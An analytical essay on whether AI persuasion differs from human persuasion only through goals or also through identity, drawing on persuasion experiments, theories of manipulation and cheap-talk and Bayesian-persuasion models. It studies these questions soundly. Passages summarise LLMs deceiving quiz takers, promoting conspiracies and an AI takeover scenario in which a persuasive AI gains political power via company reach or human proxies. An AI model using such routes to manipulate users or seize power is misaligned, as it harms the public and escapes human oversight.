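# Does influence over people depend on who is influencing them, or only on the influencer's goals? What the answer means for AI persuasion

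## What the claim says and what would test it

Social influence is any process by which one party changes what another believes or does. Persuasion is social influence through communication. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) defines it by its effect, which is to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Much persuasion now happens online, through text messages, ranked feeds, targeted advertising and conversation with chatbots. Parties, governments, companies and charities use these channels, and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly write content for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations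 already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

An *influencer* is any person, organisation or AI system that changes, or tries to change, what someone believes or does. An *operator* is whoever controls a channel or system and decides what to use it for. The *goals-only claim* is that, when influencers have the same means, who they are matters only through their goals. No author seems to defend the claim in this simple form. It is a reconstruction of the attitude, common in talk about online manipulation, that the tools are neutral and the trouble comes from the bad actors who use them. The opposing view is that an influencer's nature, abilities, position or perceived identity changes what influence it can achieve.

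Suppose a messaging app sends a city's voters a 200-word message that argues for a cap on rents, gives some figures on housing costs and asks for support. A random third of the voters get it from a local campaign, another third from a foreign state, and the rest from an AI system run by a company. All three senders want support for the cap to rise. If the goals-only claim is right, support should rise by the same amount in each group. Goals can still matter under this claim. A foreign state that didn't care about rents and wanted the city's residents to quarrel would write a different message, with different results.

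### What "identity" can mean

"Who the influencer is" covers several things, and a study can change one of them while keeping the others the same. The most obvious is whether the influencer is a human or a machine. In the example, a person typed the campaign's message and software produced the AI system's. If the wording is identical, that can be the only difference between the two messages.

An influencer's abilities are distinct from its kind, though the two usually go together. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, lists abilities in which machines may be ahead: software can generate many candidate replies and pick the most persuasive, it does not tire, and its conversation often costs less than a human's. But software lacks a body, so it has no first-hand experience of, for example, a restaurant it reviews. Recent experiments have focused particularly on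 *throughput*, how much written content a speaker produces in a given time. The elite debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems averaged 294 words in under a second. High throughput allows high *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a speaker makes in a conversation. Researchers can separate kind from ability by slowing a machine to typing speed. A human can also paste in text that a machine wrote, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting.

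An influencer's position consists of its relationships, the channels it owns and what the law allows it to do, regardless of its skill. The campaign's volunteers may be the voters' neighbours, the foreign state may face a ban on electioneering, and the company behind the AI system may own the app. Ownership matters because, as Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* points out, the reach of even a cleverly written post depends on the platform's recommender system, the software that selects what each user sees. Builders of persuasive AI hold a similar position because they can decide which views their models will argue for.

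An influencer's *actual identity* consists of its kind, abilities and position. Its *perceived identity* is what the audience believes it to be, often based on little more than a *source cue*, such as a label or signature. The two can differ, as when a foreign state signs its message as a tenants' association.

Whether the goals-only claim can be tested depends on where we draw the line between an influencer's abilities and its means. If writing speed counts as part of the means, a human and a faster machine never have the same means, so no difference in their influence could count against the claim. If every difference between influencers counts as a difference in means, the claim is true by definition. To be testable, it must limit "means" to what the channel offers everyone who uses it, such as the app, the format and the targeting options. An LLM's speed is hard to classify because it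 is something a campaign can buy when it rents the model as a tool, but part of the influencer itself when the model is the sender.

### What "goal" can mean

The obvious meaning of "goal" is what the operator wants, here more support for the rent cap. An AI system may also have an objective from training that nobody at the campaign, or even at the company, would call their own goal. Engineers often optimise recommender systems for time spent or for purchases. *Artificial Influence* describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, whose designers optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session. It reached 23, compared with nine for human text exchanges in an in-house study. The paper also describes how LaMDA, a Google language model, left the engineer Blake Lemoine convinced that it was sentient, which Google had never intended. Cardiff University's *The Dark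 Side of Digital Influence* (2024) argues more generally that the values built into automated curation need examining "quite independently of human intentions".

The goals-only claim therefore depends on what counts as a goal. If "goals" covers only what operators want, then two operators who want the same thing should have the same influence, even if one runs a system trained to inform people and the other runs a system trained to keep them typing. That is hard to believe. If "goals" also includes the training objective, the claim is easier to defend, but it then counts part of what an AI system *is* as a goal.

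An audience may also respond to what it thinks the influencer wants. A voter who learns that a foreign state sent a message may discount it because the sender is foreign or because she suspects a motive, and she may not be able to tell which. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, some after a warning that its training data leaned toward sources on the other party's side. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, yet the warning weakened its persuasion, and it changed beliefs about both what the system was and what its goals were. This result goes against the goals-only claim if only actual goals count,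 but not if perceived goals count too. Counting only actual goals is more useful, because counting perceived goals would make the claim consistent with almost any effect of reputation.

### How a test works

The easiest test is to keep the message the same and vary the label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, each written by the OpenAI model GPT-4o. Some readers were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author label. In the rent-cap case, this would mean showing the same 200 words under different signatures. If the signature changes how far people move, that counts against the goals-only claim, because the message and the actual goal are the same for every reader. If it changes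 nothing, the claim gains support, but only about perceived identity and only for the labels tested. Both of these labels signal expertise, so readers who respond to them in the same way might still react against a message labeled as coming from a foreign ministry.

Participants also have to believe the label. In this experiment, 94.6% of the AI-label group and 89.3% of the human-label group did. The control is looser in live conversation, where only the model and its instructions stay fixed. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told participants that they were chatting with either an AI or an "expert", while GPT-4o wrote the replies in both groups. People who think they are talking to a machine may write differently, which would change the model's replies. Boissin and colleagues did find a slightly narrower vocabulary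 in the AI group.

Changing only the label on a speaker doesn't test whether the speaker's actual identity matters. To test that, researchers vary the speaker and hide who it is. Hackenburg and colleagues matched each *persuadee* (the person whose belief or behaviour a study measures) at random with a human or an AI system, without saying which. Both kinds of speaker discussed the same ten UK policy questions in the same chat window. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers only that their partner could be a human or an AI. Every speaker is given the same goal, so the goals-only claim implies equal effects, and a gap counts against it. However, a bored human persuader has a different goal from the assigned one, which is a good reason to pay persuaders for results, as both teams did.

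A gap between AI and human persuaders does not by itself show which part of their actual identity produced it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the AI had targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, about the human debaters' pace. If the gap remained, something other than speed and length would have to explain it. If it closed, the AI's advantage would lie in throughput, which is an ability, and being a machine would add little by itself. People may also guess the source when the label is hidden. An instant 294-word answer is itself a cue, and persuadees rated the slowed AI as more human-like.

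The remaining design holds the speaker fixed and varies the goal. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then had an LLM argue either for it or against it. Both sides of the dispute expect belief to rise in one group and fall in the other, so the sizes of the shifts are more informative than their direction. Equal shifts would suggest that the speaker is equally persuasive whichever goal it pursues, which fits the goals-only claim. Unequal shifts might mean that true conclusions are easier to argue for, or that something about the speaker favours one goal over the other. Safety training can have the latter effect. GPT-5.2, one of the models in these experiments, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. Two operators with the same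 goal can therefore differ in what they can achieve if one has only that model and the other has a more compliant one, which counts against the claim.

We can learn more by varying both the speaker and the goal. Liu and colleagues had humans and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, steer quiz takers toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. If only goals matter, the humans and the model should be equally persuasive for both goals. If they differed only when deceiving, that would show that identity matters for some purposes and not others. A study of only truthful speakers, or of only one speaker, could not detect this.

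These designs mostly don't test the effect of an influencer's position. Hackenburg and colleagues paired strangers with strangers, and no experimenter can randomly assign ownership of a platform.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of these studies ask people to rate their agreement with a statement, or their confidence in it, from 0 to 100 before and after the message. The *persuasive effect* is the change that the message or conversation caused, in points (or percentage points, which on this scale are the same thing). Ratings drift a little on a second asking whatever happens in between, so a control group usually reads nothing or talks about something else. Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs a chat with GPT-4o on a neutral, non-political topic. In its simplest form the calculation is:

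effect = (after − before, treated group) − (after − before, control group)

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by 7.06 points among people who argued with a chatbot labelled as AI and rose by 0.82 points in the control group, an effect of 7.88 points. Published estimates usually come from regressions that also adjust for the starting rating and the topic. Costello and colleagues did not use a control group, because earlier work with the same method had found almost no change in the control group. Other studies count choices. Liu and colleagues, for example, report a compliance rate, the share of questions on which quiz takers picked the answer their partner was pushing.

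To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. The result is called Cohen's *d*. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the study by Ballot and colleagues, the changes had a standard deviation of 16.65 in the AI-label group and 5.77 in the control group, which gives a pooled standard deviation of about 12.5. Dividing the effect of 7.88 by 12.5 gives the reported *d* of 0.63.

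Standardised effects can mislead when the spread of scores differs between studies. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, a drop of 12.1 points equalled 1.06 standard deviations, probably because everyone had started out unsure and so had similar scores. DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group moved by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, nearly a third of its length, but that equalled only 0.84 standard deviations. Percentages can also mislead. The strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study cut the average shift from 1.20 to 0.86, which can be reported as 0.34 points, 0.22 standard deviations or a 28% reduction.

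Every such figure is an estimate from a sample, and a 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. When the interval for a difference includes zero, researchers call the difference non-significant. Gallegos and colleagues found that the AI label moved readers 1.04 points less than the human label, with an interval running from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. That interval includes zero, but it also includes a 2-point reduction. The messages moved people by 9.74 points on average, so the AI label could have reduced their effect by about a fifth without the study detecting it. The team had planned a sample large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and they acknowledge that the study could have missed a smaller one.

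This matters more for the goals-only claim than for most hypotheses, because it is a claim that there is no difference. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional significance test can count against "no difference" but never in its favour. Repeating the study doesn't help by itself. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that an original study and its replication will virtually always both be non-significant if the samples are small enough.

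One remedy is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the interval fits inside that margin. The labelling result from Gallegos and colleagues just fits inside a margin of 3 points but not one of 2. Costello and colleagues interpret their own null results this way. In their first study, the gap between arguing for and arguing against a conspiracy was 1.53 points, with an interval from −0.95 to 4.01, which is evidence against a gap of more than about 4 points in either direction.

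A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are with and without an effect. Boissin and colleagues report one of about 518,000 in favour of no effect, but the comparison dropped six terms from the statistical model at once (the label, the conversational style and every interaction involving them), so the figure does not measure the evidence about the label alone.

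## Arguments for and against the claim

As an argument, the goals-only claim runs roughly like this:

1. To influence people online is to take actions on a channel, such as sending a message, ranking a post or answering a question.
2. Every operator can take the same actions on the channel.
3. An action has the same effect whoever takes it.
4. Operators therefore differ in influence only because their goals lead them to take different actions.

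The conclusion does not quite follow. Two campaigns that both want support for a rent cap could use the same app to reach the same voters, and one could still win more support because it is better at finding messages that work. The argument also needs the assumption that operators with the same goal choose equally well. In symbols, let *g* be an operator's goal, *A* the set of actions it can take, *C* its way of choosing among them and *E* the audience's response to what it does. Then:

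influence = E(C(g, A))

The goals-only claim holds if *A*, *C* and *E* are the same for every operator, so that only *g* varies.

### Why people find it plausible

People have long thought of technology as neutral between its users, since a hammer drives nails for anyone who swings it. In *Understanding Media*, the media theorist Marshall McLuhan quotes General David Sarnoff, the head of the American broadcaster RCA, who said of the products of science that "it is the way they are used that determines their value". The philosopher Michael Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, finds the same idea in the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people do". But Sarnoff's remark is about value and the slogan is about blame, so someone could accept both and still expect a famous broadcaster to have more influence through a radio station than a newcomer would.

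A more direct argument starts from a hypothetical program that has no goals of its own and can produce the most convincing case for any conclusion, tailored to any audience. A political party could use it on voters, and a sect could use it to make its own members firmer believers. The harm could be great, and the users' goals would explain most of it. However, if every group had an equally good program, the balance between them might barely change. The bigger worry is that groups with more money and data would have better programs, which is a difference in ability.

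A related argument is that social media already gives whoever runs it the means to manipulate people. Platforms can use software known as a multi-armed bandit, which tries several options on users, records which ones get the desired response and shows those more often. The method isn't limited to selling products, so a government or an intruder that took over the system could use it to influence votes. This may well be true, but only a few people run such platforms.

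The media scholar Joseph Jones comes closest to the everyday view that AI is a tool and the danger comes from bad actors who use it. In Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, he argues that people should worry about who owns AI and how the owners use it, rather than about the technology. His main example is Facebook, which used AI to keep people on the platform longer to meet its revenue goals, and so helped conspiracy theories and hate speech flourish. But an owner's position matters as well as its goals, since a ten-person company with Facebook's goals would be less worrying than Facebook.

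In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Klenk imagines a rewrite in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg, and he argues that whatever is wrong with Othello's beliefs would be the same. That seems right about whether Iago manipulates Othello, but it leaves open whether a cyborg would have succeeded. Othello believes the story partly because he takes Iago for an honest comrade, and he might have checked it if he had known that it came from a machine.

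### Effects of the medium itself

McLuhan rejected Sarnoff's view, comparing it to saying that the smallpox virus is neither good nor bad until someone uses it. In a 1969 interview with *Playboy*, he called it a delusion to think that the use of a medium matters rather than its effect on people. His argument counts against the claim that only the influencer's goals matter, but it doesn't support the view that influence depends on who the influencer is. If television changes how families spend their evenings, it does so whether a church or a brewery owns the station, so neither the owner's goals nor its identity explains the change. Experiments that compare two speakers in the same chat window can't detect the medium's effects, because both groups use that window.

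Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argues that machines and structures can embody forms of power and authority, and that the design of a thing sometimes settles an issue in a community. His best-known example is about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance, which he says were deliberately built that way. Cars could pass under them but buses could not, which kept some classes of people from reaching the beaches. In this example the design served a goal, but the bridges would have the same effect under a highway department that had no such goal.

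Winner argues that other technologies require particular political relationships or are strongly compatible with them, which bears more directly on whether the influencer's identity matters. A feed that ranks posts for hundreds of millions of people needs someone to hold the data and set the ranking rule. If the feed works only when one party controls it, people can't all take the same actions through it.

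### Unequal access

A tenants' association can post on a platform and buy advertisements there, but only the platform's owner can change what every user sees first. Access is unequal in other ways too. *Artificial Influence* predicts that AI will shift persuasive power toward those who have AI experts, money and personal data. It also points out that law can change who holds this power. If a government banned companies from using persuasive AI, states and criminals might still have it.

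Even operators with the same formal rights may have different means. Klenk's alternative to neutrality is the idea of an *affordance*, a use or response that an object makes more likely, such as sitting, in the case of a chair. Klenk stresses that affordances depend on both the object and biological, psychological and social facts about the user. If so, one object can have different affordances for different people. The same button in an app may let a mayor address a whole city but let a new resident address nobody.

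A defender of the goals-only claim can reply that it was always meant to cover only operators with the same access. This limit is reasonable, and defining "means" as what the channel offers everyone already partly implies it. But it excludes the influencers people worry about most, because platform owners and AI companies have access that nobody else has. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about how an AI system might gain political power, estimates that the leading AI companies can reach almost a billion people through their chat interfaces, and argues that an AI system with influence over such a company would inherit that reach.

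### Unequal skill

Operators with the same goal and the same access can still choose differently. B. J. Fogg, who pioneered the study of computers as persuaders, listed their advantages over human persuaders in *Persuasive Technology* (2003), including persistence, anonymity, the ability to handle large amounts of data and the ease of reaching more people. A program can repeat a request every day for a year, and some people will tell it things they would hide from a doctor. *Artificial Influence* compares a doctor and an AI system that both encourage a patient to exercise. They have the same goal and can both text the patient, but months may pass before the doctor can encourage the patient again, whereas the system can check in as often as works best and adjust its wording based on all its other patients.

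The board game Diplomacy is a cleaner example because every player has the same goal and the same moves. *Artificial Influence* describes an agent that researchers trained only through self-play, on a version of the game without messages. It outperformed humans in a two-player version but did extremely badly among bots that had learned from human games. Meta later built Cicero, which chats with the other players and bases its messages on predictions of what they intend. Cicero came first in an eight-game tournament against 21 humans, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

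Skill also includes knowing what to measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) found that conversational AI could get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. Eight strategies for changing behaviour all beat the best strategy for changing attitudes. A charity that chooses messages by how much they shift opinion could therefore raise less money than a charity with the same goal that tests which messages bring in donations.

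Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that the difference between human and AI influence will be greatest among advisers. A human adviser advises a minister for a few hours a week, and the minister can check the advice with other people. A capable AI adviser could also summarise her documents, draft her replies and build trust by being right about many small things. If her colleagues rely on the same model, asking them for a second opinion may not help much. One objection is that this is deference to a competent adviser rather than persuasion, but it is still influence because it changes what the minister believes and does. A bad human adviser with the same goal could rarely influence a whole cabinet in this way at once.

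One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that superhuman persuasion may arrive long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution has had a long time to make humans good at persuading one another. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but AI systems already out-persuade expert humans in text-based experiments. Both points concern differences in ability between influencers, which wouldn't matter if influence depended only on the influencer's goals.

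In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues from the concern about scale that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to humans. This double standard would be harder to defend if a human and a machine with the same goal always had the same influence.

### The same words from different speakers

The assumption that an action has the same effect whoever takes it conflicts with an old idea in persuasion research. *Artificial Influence* adopts the view of Carl Hovland and colleagues (1953) that persuasion depends partly on the communicator's trustworthiness, perceived intentions and affiliations, and on whether the communicator can offer incentives such as money. Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says that the words that work for a big, frightening man are probably different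 from those that work for a small child, or for something that people take to be an AI.

A defender could reply that the signature is part of the action. A message from the city's housing office and the same message from a foreign state would then be different actions, so they could have different effects. But the defender could then no longer assume that every operator can take the same actions. The foreign state can't honestly sign as the housing office, and it risks exposure if it does so dishonestly. The defender can assume that the same action has the same effect whoever takes it, or that every operator can take the same actions, but not both, so identity makes a difference either way.

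Human speakers also have some things software lacks that are not matters of belief, most obviously a body. *Artificial Influence* argues that body language and other mannerisms strongly affect whom people trust, and that a system that can signal authenticity only through a screen may be at a disadvantage. A canvasser on a doorstep can also show that she walked there in the rain. The disadvantage has limits, since people in Tappin's experiments signed petitions and gave money after talking to software.

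Influence may also depend on whether the influencer has a reputation to lose. A neighbour would have to face the people she lied to about the rent cap, which gives them a reason to believe her. *Artificial Influence* lists AI's lack of reputational concerns as a strength, along with its unlimited patience for people whom others find hard to talk to. A speaker with nothing to lose can keep a difficult conversation going for as long as the other person likes, but people have less reason to trust its promises. The company behind a chatbot does have a reputation, so users may in practice be judging the company.

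Legal authority differs from both because it can work on people who aren't persuaded. If a fire officer says "You must leave the building", it is an order, but the same words from a chatbot are only a suggestion. A state can put its authority behind software, as it does with automated speeding fines, but drivers pay because of the state's authority, not the program's wording. An ordinary operator can't gain this power through skill with words.

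Shared history is harder to classify. An old friend can call in a favour or recall the last time she was right, which a new chatbot can't do. But people can build up a history with software. *Artificial Influence* cites a study of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which users fairly quickly began sharing intimate details of their lives and one described the chatbot as a "wife kind of thing". An operator with the same goals that launches an identical chatbot tomorrow will not have those relationships.

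If an AI can hire or recruit people with bodies, offices and friends, its own identity may limit it less than it seems. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that if human leaders have taken over countries, a superintelligent AI could do so by picking several ambitious people and helping the most successful of them. But the AI would then need those people's identities to succeed, so identity still matters under this argument, even if an influencer can acquire it with money or effort.

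### Manipulation without a manipulative goal

Klenk's work on manipulation raises a problem for the positive half of the claim, that goals are what matter. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) defines an action as manipulative when the manipulator aims for a person to do, think or feel something through some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons they have to do, think or feel it. The manipulator need not want to deceive or harm anyone. Klenk's example is an app that reminds people to meditate. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users reasons to meditate, but they are if the designers would have sent them anyway to raise engagement.

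This version still requires an aim, which Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces with a function. A subscription page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, and that function explains the design even if no individual intended it. YouTube's "watch next" system has the function of keeping people watching, and that function, rather than revealing reasons to viewers, explains its choices. So a system can manipulate through indifference to people's reasons, with no manipulative goal behind it.

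Some accounts define manipulation by features of the influence, such as whether it is hidden or bypasses rational thought. The trickery account defines it by the manipulator's intention to make someone violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion. Klenk, in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), objects that this definition misses a case that automation makes easy. Some software tests several versions of a web page and automatically installs the one that sells most. That version may contain a *dark pattern*, a design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A shop owner who uses the software only to increase sales doesn't intend to trick anyone, but she may still be manipulating customers because she doesn't care how the page works.

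The obvious worry is that too much will count as manipulation. Most sellers don't aim to show buyers their reasons, and parents often use whatever works to get small children into their coats. Klenk accepts this but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. But then we can know that a feed manipulates people and still know little about whether to object to it. Klenk calls avoiding an overly broad classification of generative AI a key remaining challenge.

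Klenk is defining a kind of influence, not predicting how much of it there will be. He discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks sound arguments will win. On his view she manipulates them, while a sincere politician who gave the same speech would not. The two speeches could influence voters equally. Klenk's account therefore counts against the idea that manipulation requires a bad goal, but it does not by itself show that an influencer's goals are a poor guide to how much they influence people.

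A company's feed that ranks posts only by how long they are likely to hold a user's attention is a test case for both ideas. Suppose a careful explanation of the rent cap holds the average reader for 20 seconds and a video of a landlord shouting at a tenant holds her for 50, so the feed shows the video. Over the following months, support for the cap may rise if angry posts about landlords hold attention longer than angry posts about the city council, or fall if the reverse is true. The company wanted neither result and may not know that either happened.

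On Klenk's functional view, the feed is manipulative because it would have ranked the same video first whether or not the video gave anyone a reason to watch it. The operator has no wishes about rents that could explain the feed's influence. We can call the ranking rule the goal, and it does explain which posts people see, but we could not predict from the rule alone which way opinion will move. That depends on which posts people happen to make and which ones hold attention.

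The case also gives the goals-only claim some support, because the feed's influence depends on what engineers built the system to do. If a charity bought the company and kept the ranking rule, the data and the users, the feed would show the same video. The change of operator would matter only if users learned of the sale and changed how they used the feed.

*Artificial Influence* describes a concern that recommender systems could score better on engagement by making users more predictable, for instance by making their views more extreme. Researchers at Berkeley simulated users of a recommender system and found that the users' preferences could shift differently from how they would have naturally, although it was unclear whether this happens on real platforms. If it does, the system would be changing what people want without anyone having chosen the new preferences for them.

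### The claim that survives

A weaker claim avoids these objections. If two operators have the same abilities and access, and the audience believes the same things about them, their influence differs only if their goals do. For automated systems, "goals" must include the objective that engineers built the system to pursue, because otherwise the engagement feed is a counterexample. "Access" must include relationships and legal authority as well as the right to use an app.

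The claim implies that being a machine gives an influencer no further advantage or disadvantage once its speed, skill, position and reputation match a human's. That could turn out to be false, so the claim isn't true by definition, though it may look that way. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to this when they slowed an AI system to a human pace and hid who was speaking.

Outside experiments, influencers seldom have equal abilities, equal access to people and audiences that believe the same things about them. Abilities are probably the easiest to equalise, because operators can rent the same model. *Artificial Influence* suggests that money might become all anyone needs to persuade large audiences, if companies sell persuasive AI as a service. Rich campaigns would then be closer to each other in skill but further ahead of poor ones. Access is harder to equalise, since a platform's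 owner has little reason to share control of the ranking. Audience beliefs are harder still, because they come largely from what people have seen an influencer do before. An experimenter can only make them equal by hiding or misdescribing the speaker. Differences also tend to grow. A platform with more users collects more data, which helps it choose what to show them, and people who have had good answers from an assistant are more likely to trust its next answer.

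## What models of communication predict

In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed five bases of social power, or reasons one person can get another to change. Someone with *reward* power can give the other person something she wants, and someone with *coercive* power can hurt her. *Legitimate* power rests on her belief that the influencer has a right to tell her what to do, as when a fire officer orders people out of a building. *Referent* power comes from her wish to be like the influencer or to belong to the same group, and *expert* power comes from her belief that the influencer knows more than she does.

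Raven later added a sixth base, *information*, in which the influencer gives someone a reason she can assess for herself. He treated the resulting change as independent of the person who supplied the reason. If a colleague shows an accountant that the figures on an invoice don't add up, she will still believe it after she forgets who told her, and even if she learns that he had a grudge against the supplier. With the other five bases, the change continues to depend on the influencer. A patient who takes pills on a supposed doctor's word may stop if she finds out that he was never a doctor.

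The goals-only claim is therefore most plausible for information that people can assess for themselves. But online messages rarely contain only that. A voter who reads that rents fell by 12% in another city with a rent cap can follow the argument, but she probably won't check the figure, so she also relies on whoever sent it. Economists have built models of how far a rational listener should rely on a speaker whose interests differ from hers.

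### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* is communication that the speaker can send without expense or penalty and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A *sender* knows a fact, called the *state*, that a *receiver* does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both.

Suppose a city councillor must decide how strict a rent cap to set, from 0 (no cap) to 1 (the strictest possible). The state *t* is the strictness she would choose if she knew everything about the city's housing. All she knows is that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her adviser knows *t*, but he always wants a cap that is stricter by a fixed amount *b*, his *bias*, and she knows this about him. If she sets the cap at *y*, their payoffs are:

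councillor: −(y − t)²

adviser: −(y − t − b)²

Both lose more the further the cap is from what they want. If the councillor simply believed the adviser, he would report *t* + *b* instead of *t*, so she can't simply believe him. In a 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor works out a simple arrangement that avoids this problem. The adviser says only whether *t* is "low" or "high", with the split at some value *t*₁. When the councillor hears "low", she sets the cap in the middle of the lower range, at *t*₁/2. When she hears "high", she sets it at (*t*₁ + 1)/2. For the adviser to have no reason to lie on either side of the split, he must be indifferent exactly at the split, so the cap he wants there must lie midway between her two choices:

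t₁ + b = ½ × [t₁/2 + (t₁ + 1)/2], which gives t₁ = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the split is at 0.3, and the councillor sets the cap at either 0.15 or 0.65. The adviser doesn't exaggerate, because "high" now covers such a wide range that saying it would raise the cap too far. If *t* is 0.2, he wants a cap of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65.

The adviser can't be any more precise at this bias. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* that each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Three ranges would have lengths *x*, *x* + 4*b* and *x* + 8*b*, which can add up to 1 only if 12*b* is less than 1, so *b* must be below about 0.083. If *b* is 0.25 or more, even two ranges are impossible, so the adviser can convey nothing and the councillor sets the cap at 0.5 whatever the adviser says. Crawford and Sobel showed that communication takes this form under much more general assumptions.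 Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem stands.

This is close to a mathematical version of the goals-only claim. If a neighbour, a foreign state and an AI system all know *t* and the councillor knows they have the same bias, she will learn the same amount from each. However, influence depends on how far apart the sender's and receiver's goals are, not on the sender's goal alone. A tenants' association can tell more to a councillor who nearly agrees with it than to one who opposes it, even though the association wants the same thing in both cases.

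The adviser's influence makes the cap fit the facts better, but doesn't make it stricter on average. With a bias of 0.1, the councillor chooses 0.15 in 30% of cases and 0.65 in 70%, which averages 0.5, the cap she would have set without him. Her average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.031, and he gains from this too.

The influencer's identity can still matter because of custom. The model always has a second equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither party gains by changing alone), in which the councillor ignores every message, so the adviser has no reason to say anything informative. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) explain in *Strategic Information Transmission* that Sobel and Crawford expected people to settle on the most informative equilibrium, partly because it is better for everyone. But if people are used to ignoring automated messages and reading letters from advisers, an AI system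 and a human with the same known bias could have very different influence.

A speaker with an obvious and extreme goal can also be informative when there is more than one thing to talk about. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two products and only wants to sell one of them, no matter which. He therefore has no reason to lie about which is better for the buyer. If he tells her the truth, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and she gains too. A shop's chatbot could be credible for the same reason, but not if the shop earned more on one of the products.

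### When the listener is unsure of the speaker's goals

The councillor knew her adviser's bias, but people often have to guess what a speaker wants. Suppose a voter thinks there is an even chance that a rent cap would make housing cheaper. A speaker who knows the answer tells her that it would. With probability *q* the speaker is honest, and says "yes" only if it is true. Otherwise the speaker says "yes" whatever the facts are. After hearing "yes", the voter should believe the claim with probability:

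½ ÷ [½ + ½(1 − q)] = 1/(2 − q)

If *q* is 0.9, this is 0.91. If *q* is 0.5, it is 0.67, and if *q* is 0 she stays at 0.5.

Suppose a local nurse and a chatbot from an unknown company would both say "yes" regardless of the facts. The voter thinks the nurse is honest with probability 0.9 and the chatbot with probability 0.5. The nurse's "yes" raises the voter's belief by 41 percentage points and the chatbot's by 17, although both speakers have the same goal and give the same answer. Identity matters here as evidence about goals. If the voter knew what both speakers wanted, she would ignore them equally. The example counts against the goals-only claim if that claim is about speakers' actual goals rather than the goals she attributes to them. The bias warning that weakened ChatGPT's persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment may have worked like a reduction in *q*.

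### Bayesian persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses what evidence the receiver will see. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor ran an investigation that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

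The prosecutor does better with a less accurate investigation, one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in every seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she knows that the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so she convicts all 60. She isn't deceived, because she knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it. But she gains nothing from it, because she is right about 70 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted all 100.

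The result depends on the prosecutor's ability to commit to choosing the investigation openly and reporting its findings honestly. If he could instead investigate in private and tell the judge whatever he liked, he would say "guilty" every time, and she would ignore him and convict nobody. The prosecutor's goal, the defendants and the judge are the same in both cases, yet the conviction rate is 60% in one and zero in the other. This is probably the clearest counterexample to the goals-only claim in any of these models, and it doesn't require the judge to be mistaken about anything.

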